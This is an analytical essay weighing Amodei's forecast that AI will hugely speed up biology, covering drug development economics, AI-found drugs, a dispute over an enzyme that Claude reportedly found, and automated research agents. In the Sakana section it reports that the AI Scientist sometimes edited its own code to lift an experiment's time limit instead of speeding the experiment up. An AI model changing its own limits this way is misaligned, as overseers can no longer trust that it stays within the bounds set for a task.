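Many people who distrust AI companies still hope that AGI will cure diseases. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest account of how it might. He predicts that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. He thinks doctors might by then be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and that people might live to 150.

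Amodei expects many details of his forecast to be wrong, and at least one goes beyond the trend he cites for it. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years.

The five to ten years begin once there is "powerful AI", the term Amodei prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can control laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated this definition in January 2026 in a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expected such a system within a year or two, so the forecast period would end between 2032 and 2038. The lack of cures in 2026 therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but people can already check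 its reasoning.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Economists would call the added benefit a marginal return. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gets a low marginal return from hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that limit the return to intelligence.

Research often has to wait for physical processes. Cells take days to grow, and a scientist often needs the result of one experiment before she can design the next. Some fields also lack data. Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their many ingenious theories, and smarter physicists might do little better without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are also too complex to predict far ahead. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast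 useful for only about ten more days.

People also set limits, through laws on clinical trials and their own habits, and Amodei assumes a well-behaved machine would stay within them. Finally, intelligence cannot overcome the laws of physics.

Most of these limits can loosen. A machine might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help design faster trials. Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. In terms of the economists' speed-up formula, he expects the slow part to shrink.

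Some readers on the LessWrong forum thought Amodei was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, one objected that he gives no reason why AI should stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote, saying that he expects AI to improve itself but thinks the extra intelligence will matter less and less as the other limits take over. Another reader argued that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, which is plausible only where human labour causes most of the delay.

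### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei imagines AI mainly as a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing methods and telling people or robots which experiments to run, so it would have to be much more general than AlphaFold.

He thinks a few discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, which lets scientists edit a chosen gene. He believes the rate of these discoveries could rise at least tenfold if many more talented researchers were looking for them.

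If these discoveries drove exactly half of progress, and the other half continued at its old pace, biology would move 5.5 times as fast. That would give 55 years of progress in ten years, but only about 27 in five. Amodei gets a larger figure by assuming the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

He gives several reasons for thinking that intelligence limits these discoveries. The same few people often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many successful projects were small and poorly funded. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so machines could work on many at once. Some also came years later than they could have. His main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

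The history of CRISPR only partly supports Amodei's argument. Biologists noticed the repeating DNA sequences in 1987, but they did not show that these were part of an immune system until 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. An important clue was that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, which nobody could have noticed before researchers had sequenced enough viruses. A smarter biologist might still have saved some years, but part of the delay came from missing data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself describes. His other evidence is also weak because he looks only at successes, and a scientist who has made one great discovery finds it easier to get money and good colleagues for the next.

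He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to follow others and few work the first time. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one.

### Eroom's law

The history of drug development is a test of his argument, because scientists' tools have already improved enormously. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. This trend is called "Eroom's law", after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over those 60 years, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold.

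*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain how this could happen while research tools improved so much. A chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as a decade or so earlier. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet drugs were more likely to fail in trials than they had been in the 1970s.

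Their explanation centres on "predictive validity". Researchers can't try every compound on people, so they use models such as cells in a dish or mice with a similar disease. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks compounds in nearly the same order as tests in people would. Scannell and Bosley measure this as a correlation, which is 0 if the model's ranking is useless and 1 if it is perfect.

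In their mathematical model, every compound has a laboratory score and a score for how well it would work in people. Researchers take only the compounds with the best laboratory scores into trials. If they test more compounds, they can afford to be choosier. Suppose that 1% of all compounds would work in people. Scannell and Bosley's equations then give these chances that a chosen compound works:

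| Compounds tested for each one chosen | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 14% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 21% | 35% |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many compounds raises the chance of success from 14% to 21%. The extra testing achieves almost nothing if the correlation is 0.1. Improving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the chance of success from 14% to 23% without any more testing. Most drug researchers would notice a tenfold increase in testing immediately, but would consider a difference of 0.1 in the correlation small or impossible to measure.

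Scannell and Bosley also suggest why the models have become worse on average. A good model leads to good treatments, after which researchers have less reason to keep using it, so the diseases that still lack good treatments are often those with bad models. A mouse with a bacterial infection, for example, is a fairly good test of whether an antibiotic works, and doctors have had good antibiotics for decades. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's disease, so researchers rely on poorer imitations of it.

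Other evidence suggests that laboratory results are often unreliable. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories cannot reproduce 75% to 90% of early-stage results from leading journals. It also reports that stroke treatments that worked in animals have not worked in patients, despite massive investment.

Eroom's law is a serious problem for the claim that medical progress mostly follows from better tools. Genome sequencing is on Amodei's list of great discoveries, yet for decades it became faster while drugs became more expensive to develop. He can reply that progress would have been slower without sequencing. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the decline in drug research productivity had stopped around 2010. One explanation they offered was better information about which biological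 targets matter in people, some of it from genetics. Sequencing may therefore have taken decades to improve drug development.

An AI that only produced more compounds would run into the problem Scannell and Bosley describe. Amodei hopes AI will invent better laboratory models, which could do a great deal of good. But researchers can check whether a new laboratory model predicts what happens in people only by comparing it with results from people, which come slowly.

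### How much time faster discovery would save

Suppose a drug takes five years to discover, seven to test in people and one for regulators to review. These figures are illustrative, but their total of 13 years is within the 10 to 15 that Buntz (2025) gives as typical in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*. Suppose also that one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
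|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Discovery takes one month | about 8 | 10 |
| Half of drugs succeed in trials | 13 | 50 |
| Both | about 8 | 50 |

Cutting discovery to a month makes it 60 times faster but saves only about five of the 13 years. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% gives patients five times as many new drugs from the same number of trials, though it doesn't shorten any trial. Picking drugs that are more likely to succeed may therefore be worth more than speeding up discovery.

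Even with both changes, an eight-year wait is too long for Amodei's forecast. Only drugs discovered in the first two years of the decade would reach patients before it ended, and scientists would have little chance to learn from one round of trials before starting the next. Amodei assumes that a drug could get through trials and review in about a year, which would allow several attempts.

He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need many patients to separate its effect from chance. A trial of a drug with a large effect needs far fewer. In a hypothetical trial, researchers give a preventive drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000, all from a group in which 1% develop the disease each year. If the drug prevents every case, about ten people on the placebo and none on the drug will develop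 the disease in the first year, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. If it prevents only half, researchers would need about 65 cases in total to be reasonably confident of detecting the effect, which would take more than four years.

Amodei is right that very good drugs can have shorter trials. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months. That was an emergency authorisation, and the conditions were unusually helpful. The virus was infecting so many people that cases soon appeared in the placebo group, and governments had paid for factories in advance. Trials for many other diseases can't produce results so quickly. If a treatment must begin 20 years before symptoms appear, a one-year trial can't show that it works, however effective it is, unless doctors find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei admits in a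 footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the ten years he forecasts but not yet be able to tell.

Regulators also look for harm, and some side effects appear only after years or in one out of thousands of people. These are no easier to find when a drug is more effective.

AI can already save time on trial paperwork. Anthropic said in 2025 that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut its time on documents for a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, Buntz reports. Ten weeks is less than 2% of a ten-year timeline, though a company may save that time more than once.

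### Rentosertib and other drugs in trials

The best-known drug discovered with AI is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue slowly fills the lungs for no known reason. Most patients die within a few years of diagnosis. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, Insilico used AI to look for suspicious patterns of gene activity and identified a protein called TNIK as a target. A second, generative system then designed molecules to block TNIK.

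*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico's team went from finding the target to choosing a drug for further development in about 18 months, compared with five years in the example above. The team then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

The next trial, phase 2a, tested the drug in patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes its design. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups, which took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo. Treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, and patients could keep taking their usual medicines. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether the drug was safe. Most patients tolerated it, though a few had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

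The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, but a conference summary, *ERS Congress 2025*, gives the gain as 188 millilitres.

The result is promising because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But each group had only about 18 people, so one patient whose capacity rose by 500 millilitres would have raised the group's average by about 28 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. The final trials of nintedanib, an existing drug for the same disease, lasted 52 weeks, according to *First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib* (Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues, 2016).

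Rentosertib's effect is not obviously larger than that of drugs found in other ways. *ERS Congress 2025* also describes an early trial of buloxibutid, from a family of compounds that chemists developed in the early 2000s. After 36 weeks, patients taking it had gained an average of 23 millilitres, while the comparison group had lost 114. The difference was 137 millilitres, compared with 119 for rentosertib, although the trials are too different to compare fairly.

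Other drugs developed with AI have had mixed results. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed a phase 2 trial in 2023. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now owned by Takeda, succeeded in two large final-stage trials in 2025, but its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulations, so it is debatable how much AI contributed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of the AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 out of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, only four out of ten had succeeded, which is about average. The samples are small, but the results fit Scannell and Bosley's argument. AI seems to have helped chemists design safe molecules more than it has helped anyone predict which molecules will treat a disease.

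AI has benefited patients by helping to find a new use for at least one existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used their software to search for medicines that might treat COVID-19, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths among patients in hospital, and American regulators approved it for that use in 2022. It reached patients quickly in part because doctors already knew a lot about its safety.

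Only people in trials have received rentosertib. General models such as Claude and GPT have not produced a cure available to patients, and a drug that one of them proposed in 2025 could hardly have finished its trials by late 2026. Sam Altman's hopes are more modest than Amodei's on this point. In October 2026 he said he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years, and that testing and review would take more time, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*.

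### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries of tools like CRISPR. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude might have found one. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search databases of DNA, mostly from microbes and viruses, for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude started from five examples.

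NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 AI agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in about 21 hours. They picked out 3,500, then narrowed those to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. CRISPR also involves repeats, so Amodei wrote that the system might be a new way to edit genes. Anthropic said that such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

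Nobody has shown what the system does or whether it edits genes, but shares in gene-editing companies fell. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's announcement.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first found them in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing covering them. His group had not yet published this work, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude while using it for his work. He said the group had recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic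 did, and had told Claude about an analysis of the same experimental data that its agents later used. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field already knew about the enzymes.

Mestre suspects that Anthropic trained later models on his conversations but says he can't be sure. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. It acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims credit only for connecting it with the repeats.

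Even if Anthropic is right about the training, Mestre's group seems to have made the connection first. Claude would then have rediscovered in a day something specialists had already found, much as the robot Adam reached some conclusions about yeast that other scientists had already published. That would still be impressive evidence of ability and speed. If Claude had learned about the repeats from Mestre, the search would be much weaker evidence. Both sides' accounts also leave open the possibility that Claude learned about the enzymes, though not necessarily the repeats, from a patent filing, since filings normally become public after 18 months.

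Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing its exact prompts and a full record of what the agents did, or by repeating the search with a model it had finished training before Mestre shared his drafts. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude. If other scientists become afraid to show their unpublished work to AI systems, the systems will be less useful to them.

### From a cure to a benefit

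An effective drug may still not reach the people who need it. Since 2013 doctors have had pills that cure more than 90% of people with hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people were living with the infection in 2022, and that only about a fifth of those infected had been treated since 2015. Most had never been diagnosed. Cheap tests and clinics that offer the pills would help them more than another discovery.

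Amodei expects this to be less of a problem in medicine than elsewhere. He thinks people generally use new drugs once they exist, unlike nuclear power or supersonic aircraft, which rules and fears have held back. This is largely true in rich countries. He treats access in poor countries as a separate and harder problem, so his forecast for biology is mainly about what doctors will be able to do, and less about how many people will benefit. AI might improve access by making drugs cheaper to manufacture or diagnoses easier, but governments could still decline to pay for them.

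Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about biology and drug development, raises a different objection in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026). She argues that AI's defenders have settled on curing cancer as the one benefit that might make up for almost everything else, and she thinks this misunderstands what people are afraid of. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% said they were worried about losing jobs to AI, and other polls suggest that people would rather have good jobs than government payments. Teslo concludes that people fear losing their place in society and control over their lives, which a cure would not give back. She considers curing disease a noble mission, but not worth making most people's lives permanently less meaningful.

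Teslo is probably right that promises of cures won't calm people worried about their work. Her moral claim is harder to accept without knowing how large each effect would be. A person who dies of cancer at 40 also loses control over her life, and her children might not agree that protecting other people's jobs was worth more. But Teslo says she is not trying to settle whether people have to choose between cures and purpose. If they can have both, her argument is a reason to plan for both, and Amodei's essay also discusses work and meaning.

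Others want AI companies to take their own promises more seriously. In November 2026 Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, wrote in the conservative outlet Townhall that Americans were entitled to ask which diseases AI had cured since Amodei's essay. He cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run AI for users, and says the rest goes to AI that improves itself. He wants them to promise at least 75% of it to businesses, researchers and the public. Meta has already pledged to use most of its computing power to serve people. Thayer also wants the Genesis Mission, the government's programme to automate research, to focus on curing cancer before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

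This would respond to two common complaints by slowing the work that many researchers consider most dangerous and directing AI towards something almost everyone wants. But the 75% target wouldn't guarantee any medical research, because a company could meet it by running more chatbots and writing more advertisements. Thayer also suggests that computing power may now be the bottleneck in medicine, but AlphaFold needed very little computing compared with a large language model, and the evidence from drug development points to poor laboratory models and slow trials instead. His deadline is about two years away, less than a third of the time the trials alone take in the example above.

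## Systems built to do research by themselves, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's biologists chose the subject before they asked Claude to look for interesting enzymes, and they interpreted its finds afterwards. Since 2024, several companies have built systems meant to do more of the research, from the first idea to the finished paper. They have mostly tried these systems in biology and in AI research, where a success would also help build the next system.

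### One turn of the research cycle

The robot Adam could study only yeast genes, because its makers had programmed the theory into it. The newer systems use large language models, which are trained on text about nearly every subject, so they can start work in a field without that preparation. A model proposes ideas, searches for earlier work on them, writes and runs a program or requests a laboratory experiment, scores the outcome, and uses the score to decide what to try next. Often several copies of the model share the work, with some proposing ideas and others criticising them.

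For example, a researcher might give such a system a small neural network that reads handwritten digits and ask it to find a better way to train the network. The system lists 20 ideas. One is to show the network neat digits first and messy ones later. The system searches a database of papers, finds that researchers were already testing this in 2009, and changes the idea to showing upright digits first and slanted ones later. It writes a program to test this. The program crashes, so the system reads the error message and fixes the mistake.

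The ordinary network then classifies 98.1% of the test digits correctly, and the new one 98.3%. Before writing a paper about this, a careful system, unlike a hasty one, trains both networks five more times from different random starting points. It finds that their scores vary by 0.3 points between runs, so the 0.2-point improvement may be luck. It notes this and returns to its list.

All this might take an hour, and hundreds of copies could do it at once. But testing so many ideas also produces many false positives. Suppose a system tries 100 ideas, of which five work, and its test passes 80% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't. It will report about nine successes, of which only about four are real. Testing the nine again would expose most of the false ones. Retesting takes little time or money if the experiment is a short program, but a lot of both if it requires growing crops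 for a season.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released the AI Scientist in August 2024. People gave it a working program for one of three small problems in machine learning. General models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then proposed changes to the program, checked whether the ideas were new, ran experiments, drew graphs and wrote a paper. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce. Sakana also built an automated reviewer, which judged some of the papers good enough for a leading conference.

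Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart (2025) tested the AI Scientist independently and found that five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. It classed well-known techniques as new, its papers cited a median of five sources, and some papers contained invented numbers or the words "Conclusions Here" in place of conclusions. Sakana itself had noticed that when an experiment ran for too long, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. Beel and his colleagues still thought that a system able to produce a whole paper for a few dollars was a big step.

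A second version, from April 2025, did not need a starting program. It tried several versions of an experiment, kept the most promising ones and tried variations on them. Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from a machine, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as it had agreed to do. The paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar things in new ways did not work.

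This was the first well-documented case of a fully machine-written paper passing human review, but the standard was modest. Workshops of this kind accept 60% to 70% of papers, while the main conference accepts 20% to 30%. Sakana judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also chosen the general topic and picked the three papers from a larger number, so they did some of the selecting that a good scientist does.

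### Hypotheses for biologists to test

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, leaves the experiments to people. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and copies of the model Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses. In a tournament, the model debates the merits of two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner, which gains rating points as a chess player would. The points reflect Gemini's own judgments, so a high score doesn't show that a hypothesis is true. Other copies combine and improve the top-rated hypotheses.

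José Penadés of Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. His team had spent years working out the answer but had not yet published it. Within two days, the system's top hypothesis was the team's own answer, that the DNA takes tails from various viruses and uses them to get into new bacteria. *New Scientist* later pointed out that a 2023 paper by Penadés's team, which the system had access to, already described the DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés told the magazine that all the parts of the answer had been published and that the system had put them together. The ability to combine published findings is useful and close to what Brockman hoped for when he imagined a machine that knows every speciality, but the result was a smaller advance than the early reports suggested.

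The co-scientist also suggested three types of drug for liver scarring when Gary Peltz, a Stanford geneticist, asked it for treatments. Two of the three reduced scarring in liver tissue grown in his laboratory, while drugs aimed at the two targets he had picked himself did not. But five choices are too few to compare the system with an expert, and scientists already knew that drugs of the two successful types could reduce scarring.

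Robin, which FutureHouse described in May 2025, went through the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and analysis twice. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which cells behind the retina stop clearing away waste. Robin read the literature, suggested making the cells clear more waste, and listed drugs that might do it. People tested some of these on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the measurements and found that the best drug blocks an enzyme called ROCK. It then proposed an experiment to find out why the drug worked, analysed the results, and suggested more drugs. One of them, ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, worked even better.

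The project took about two and a half months. People chose the disease, did all the laboratory work and wrote the paper. Biologists had already linked ROCK to macular degeneration. Nobody has shown that Robin's drug, ripasudil, helps patients with the dry form, and the trials still needed will take a long time. Other developers are trying to automate more of the laboratory work. OpenAI and Molecule.one describe a "near-autonomous AI chemist" that used GPT-5.4 to improve an important reaction for making drugs.

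Kosmos does no laboratory work. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released it in November 2025. A scientist supplies data and a goal, and Kosmos analyses the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Its agents share a running record of what they have found, so that one can build on another's work. In a typical run they read about 1,500 papers and write 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in the final report cites a paper or a piece of code, which makes it possible to check. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports:

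| Type of statement | Statements checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining several findings | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was weakest at interpretation, the step where a discovery would be made. Errors also compound. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is only a 32% chance that all five are right. A scientist who wants to rely on the conclusion therefore has to check most of the argument.

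Scientists who worked with Edison estimated that a long Kosmos run did work that would have taken them about six months. Of the seven discoveries Edison presented, four were new and three reproduced human results that Kosmos had not accessed. Edison also warned that Kosmos often pursues patterns that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that getting a good result may take several runs. People still collect the data, choose the questions and discard the bad runs.

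### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI research they have automated. Whether that research can keep speeding itself up depends on the conditions in the economists' feedback models.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

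OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) counts only tasks that agents finished by themselves. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

This increase matters because it changes how much time an agent can save. Suppose a researcher has a task that would take her three hours. She spends ten minutes explaining it to an agent and 30 minutes checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. At March's success rate, this takes her 179 minutes on average, saving one minute. At October's rate, it takes 137 minutes, saving 43. But if checking takes 90 minutes, she loses 17 minutes even at October's rate. Checking can take that long because, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour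 research tasks*, work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

The averages also do not show the large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar and from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian report on the same study. Its rows include both broad categories and particular tasks.

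| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

Agents did best at watching, explaining and reporting, and worst at building things that other people's work would depend on. In September, planning what to work on made up a tiny part of their work, so their overall success rate is weak evidence of how well they would choose a direction.

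OpenAI measured all this itself. For the September report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases the system could not decide. The company also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers have learned what agents are good at, or it can understate the improvement if they trust the agents with harder work.

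In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks even these figures should disappoint people who expect superintelligence soon. He estimates that the tasks agents finish four times out of five are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, were more than 30 times longer. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a correct answer, but real tasks often lack both. His comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on benchmarks. It is a weaker reason to think agents are not useful, because an agent that succeeds half the time can still save work when its failures are easy to spot.

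### What the measures of acceleration measure

Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In September it reported a share of 26%, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The share can also be misleading. If a team does 74 projects and Claude leads another 26 that nobody would have had time for, Claude leads 26% of the work but has not replaced anyone. Those 26 projects might be very valuable, or they might not be worth doing.

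METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is the nearest thing to an outside check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. People mostly used the models as assistants, and METR found few fully autonomous contributions.

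Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those with the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees are right, both findings can be true. By the speed-up formula, doing 45% of the work 12 times faster makes all the work together only 1.7 times faster. That is about the speed-up AI would have produced if it caused 80% of the doubling.

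Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a fair reason for secrecy if the acceleration is dangerous, but the public must then rely on the judgement of METR, which admits it is unsure how to interpret some of the data.

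People disagree about what the METR report shows. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks full self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Naam points out that Anthropic spent part of this time catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the faster progress to higher spending and other inputs. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Its index also favours tasks that are easy to check.

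OpenAI's figures show that the time its agents spent working rose 11-fold between May and October 2026, from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day, but this has not yet produced anything like a matching increase in progress. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal capabilities index since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured a trend of 14 points a year from late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, however, and ideas from October may not show up in a finished model until 2027.

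### Two rejected papers

All these figures come from companies studying their own work, or from people who depended on a company for access. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues (2026) devised an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked two teams with unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents those questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The teams then reviewed the agents' papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

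The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming, but both teams clearly rejected the papers. Kirgis and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong, and Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises what they found. The agents had proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

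The agents had other copies of the model review their drafts, and these reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. When the agents learned that their data could not support a conclusion, they mostly added a sentence admitting the problem and carried on, whereas a good scientist would have looked for better data.

The study included only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan are well-known sceptics about explosive AI progress, though they recruited colleagues who disagreed with them and described the disagreements. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the fault is less likely to be peculiar to Claude. But both runs used the same kind of supporting software, and better software might help agents manage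 their time and budget better. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have come out since. The study is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could do most of the tasks in a research project and still fail at the project, but poor evidence of how long this will last.

### More papers and more knowledge

Even a system whose papers passed review might add little to science. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that scientists publish hundreds of times as many papers a year as they did in 1900, while several measures suggest that progress has stayed level or slowed. They compare AI that produces more papers to extra lanes on a road that leads to a toll booth. If scientists' limited time to read and check papers is holding up progress, more papers will add to the backlog.

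They also worry that good predictions can remove the pressure to find good explanations. Ancient astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe and predicted the planets' movements quite well by adding circles on top of circles. A machine could have improved the predictions by adding more circles, which might have given astronomers even less reason to try putting the Sun in the middle.

This argument is strongest for fields that have no quick test of whether a result is right. A faster way to multiply matrices is useful as soon as a computer confirms it, and proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof, may be able to confirm results in much of mathematics. Machines could also help check research in other fields by looking for errors in data and code. The argument is therefore a reason to put more effort into checking, but it doesn't show that AI must slow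 science down.

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans (2026) looked for the effects of AI in 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences. For their *Nature* paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, they trained a language model to recognise papers whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.8 times as many citations and began leading projects more than a year earlier.

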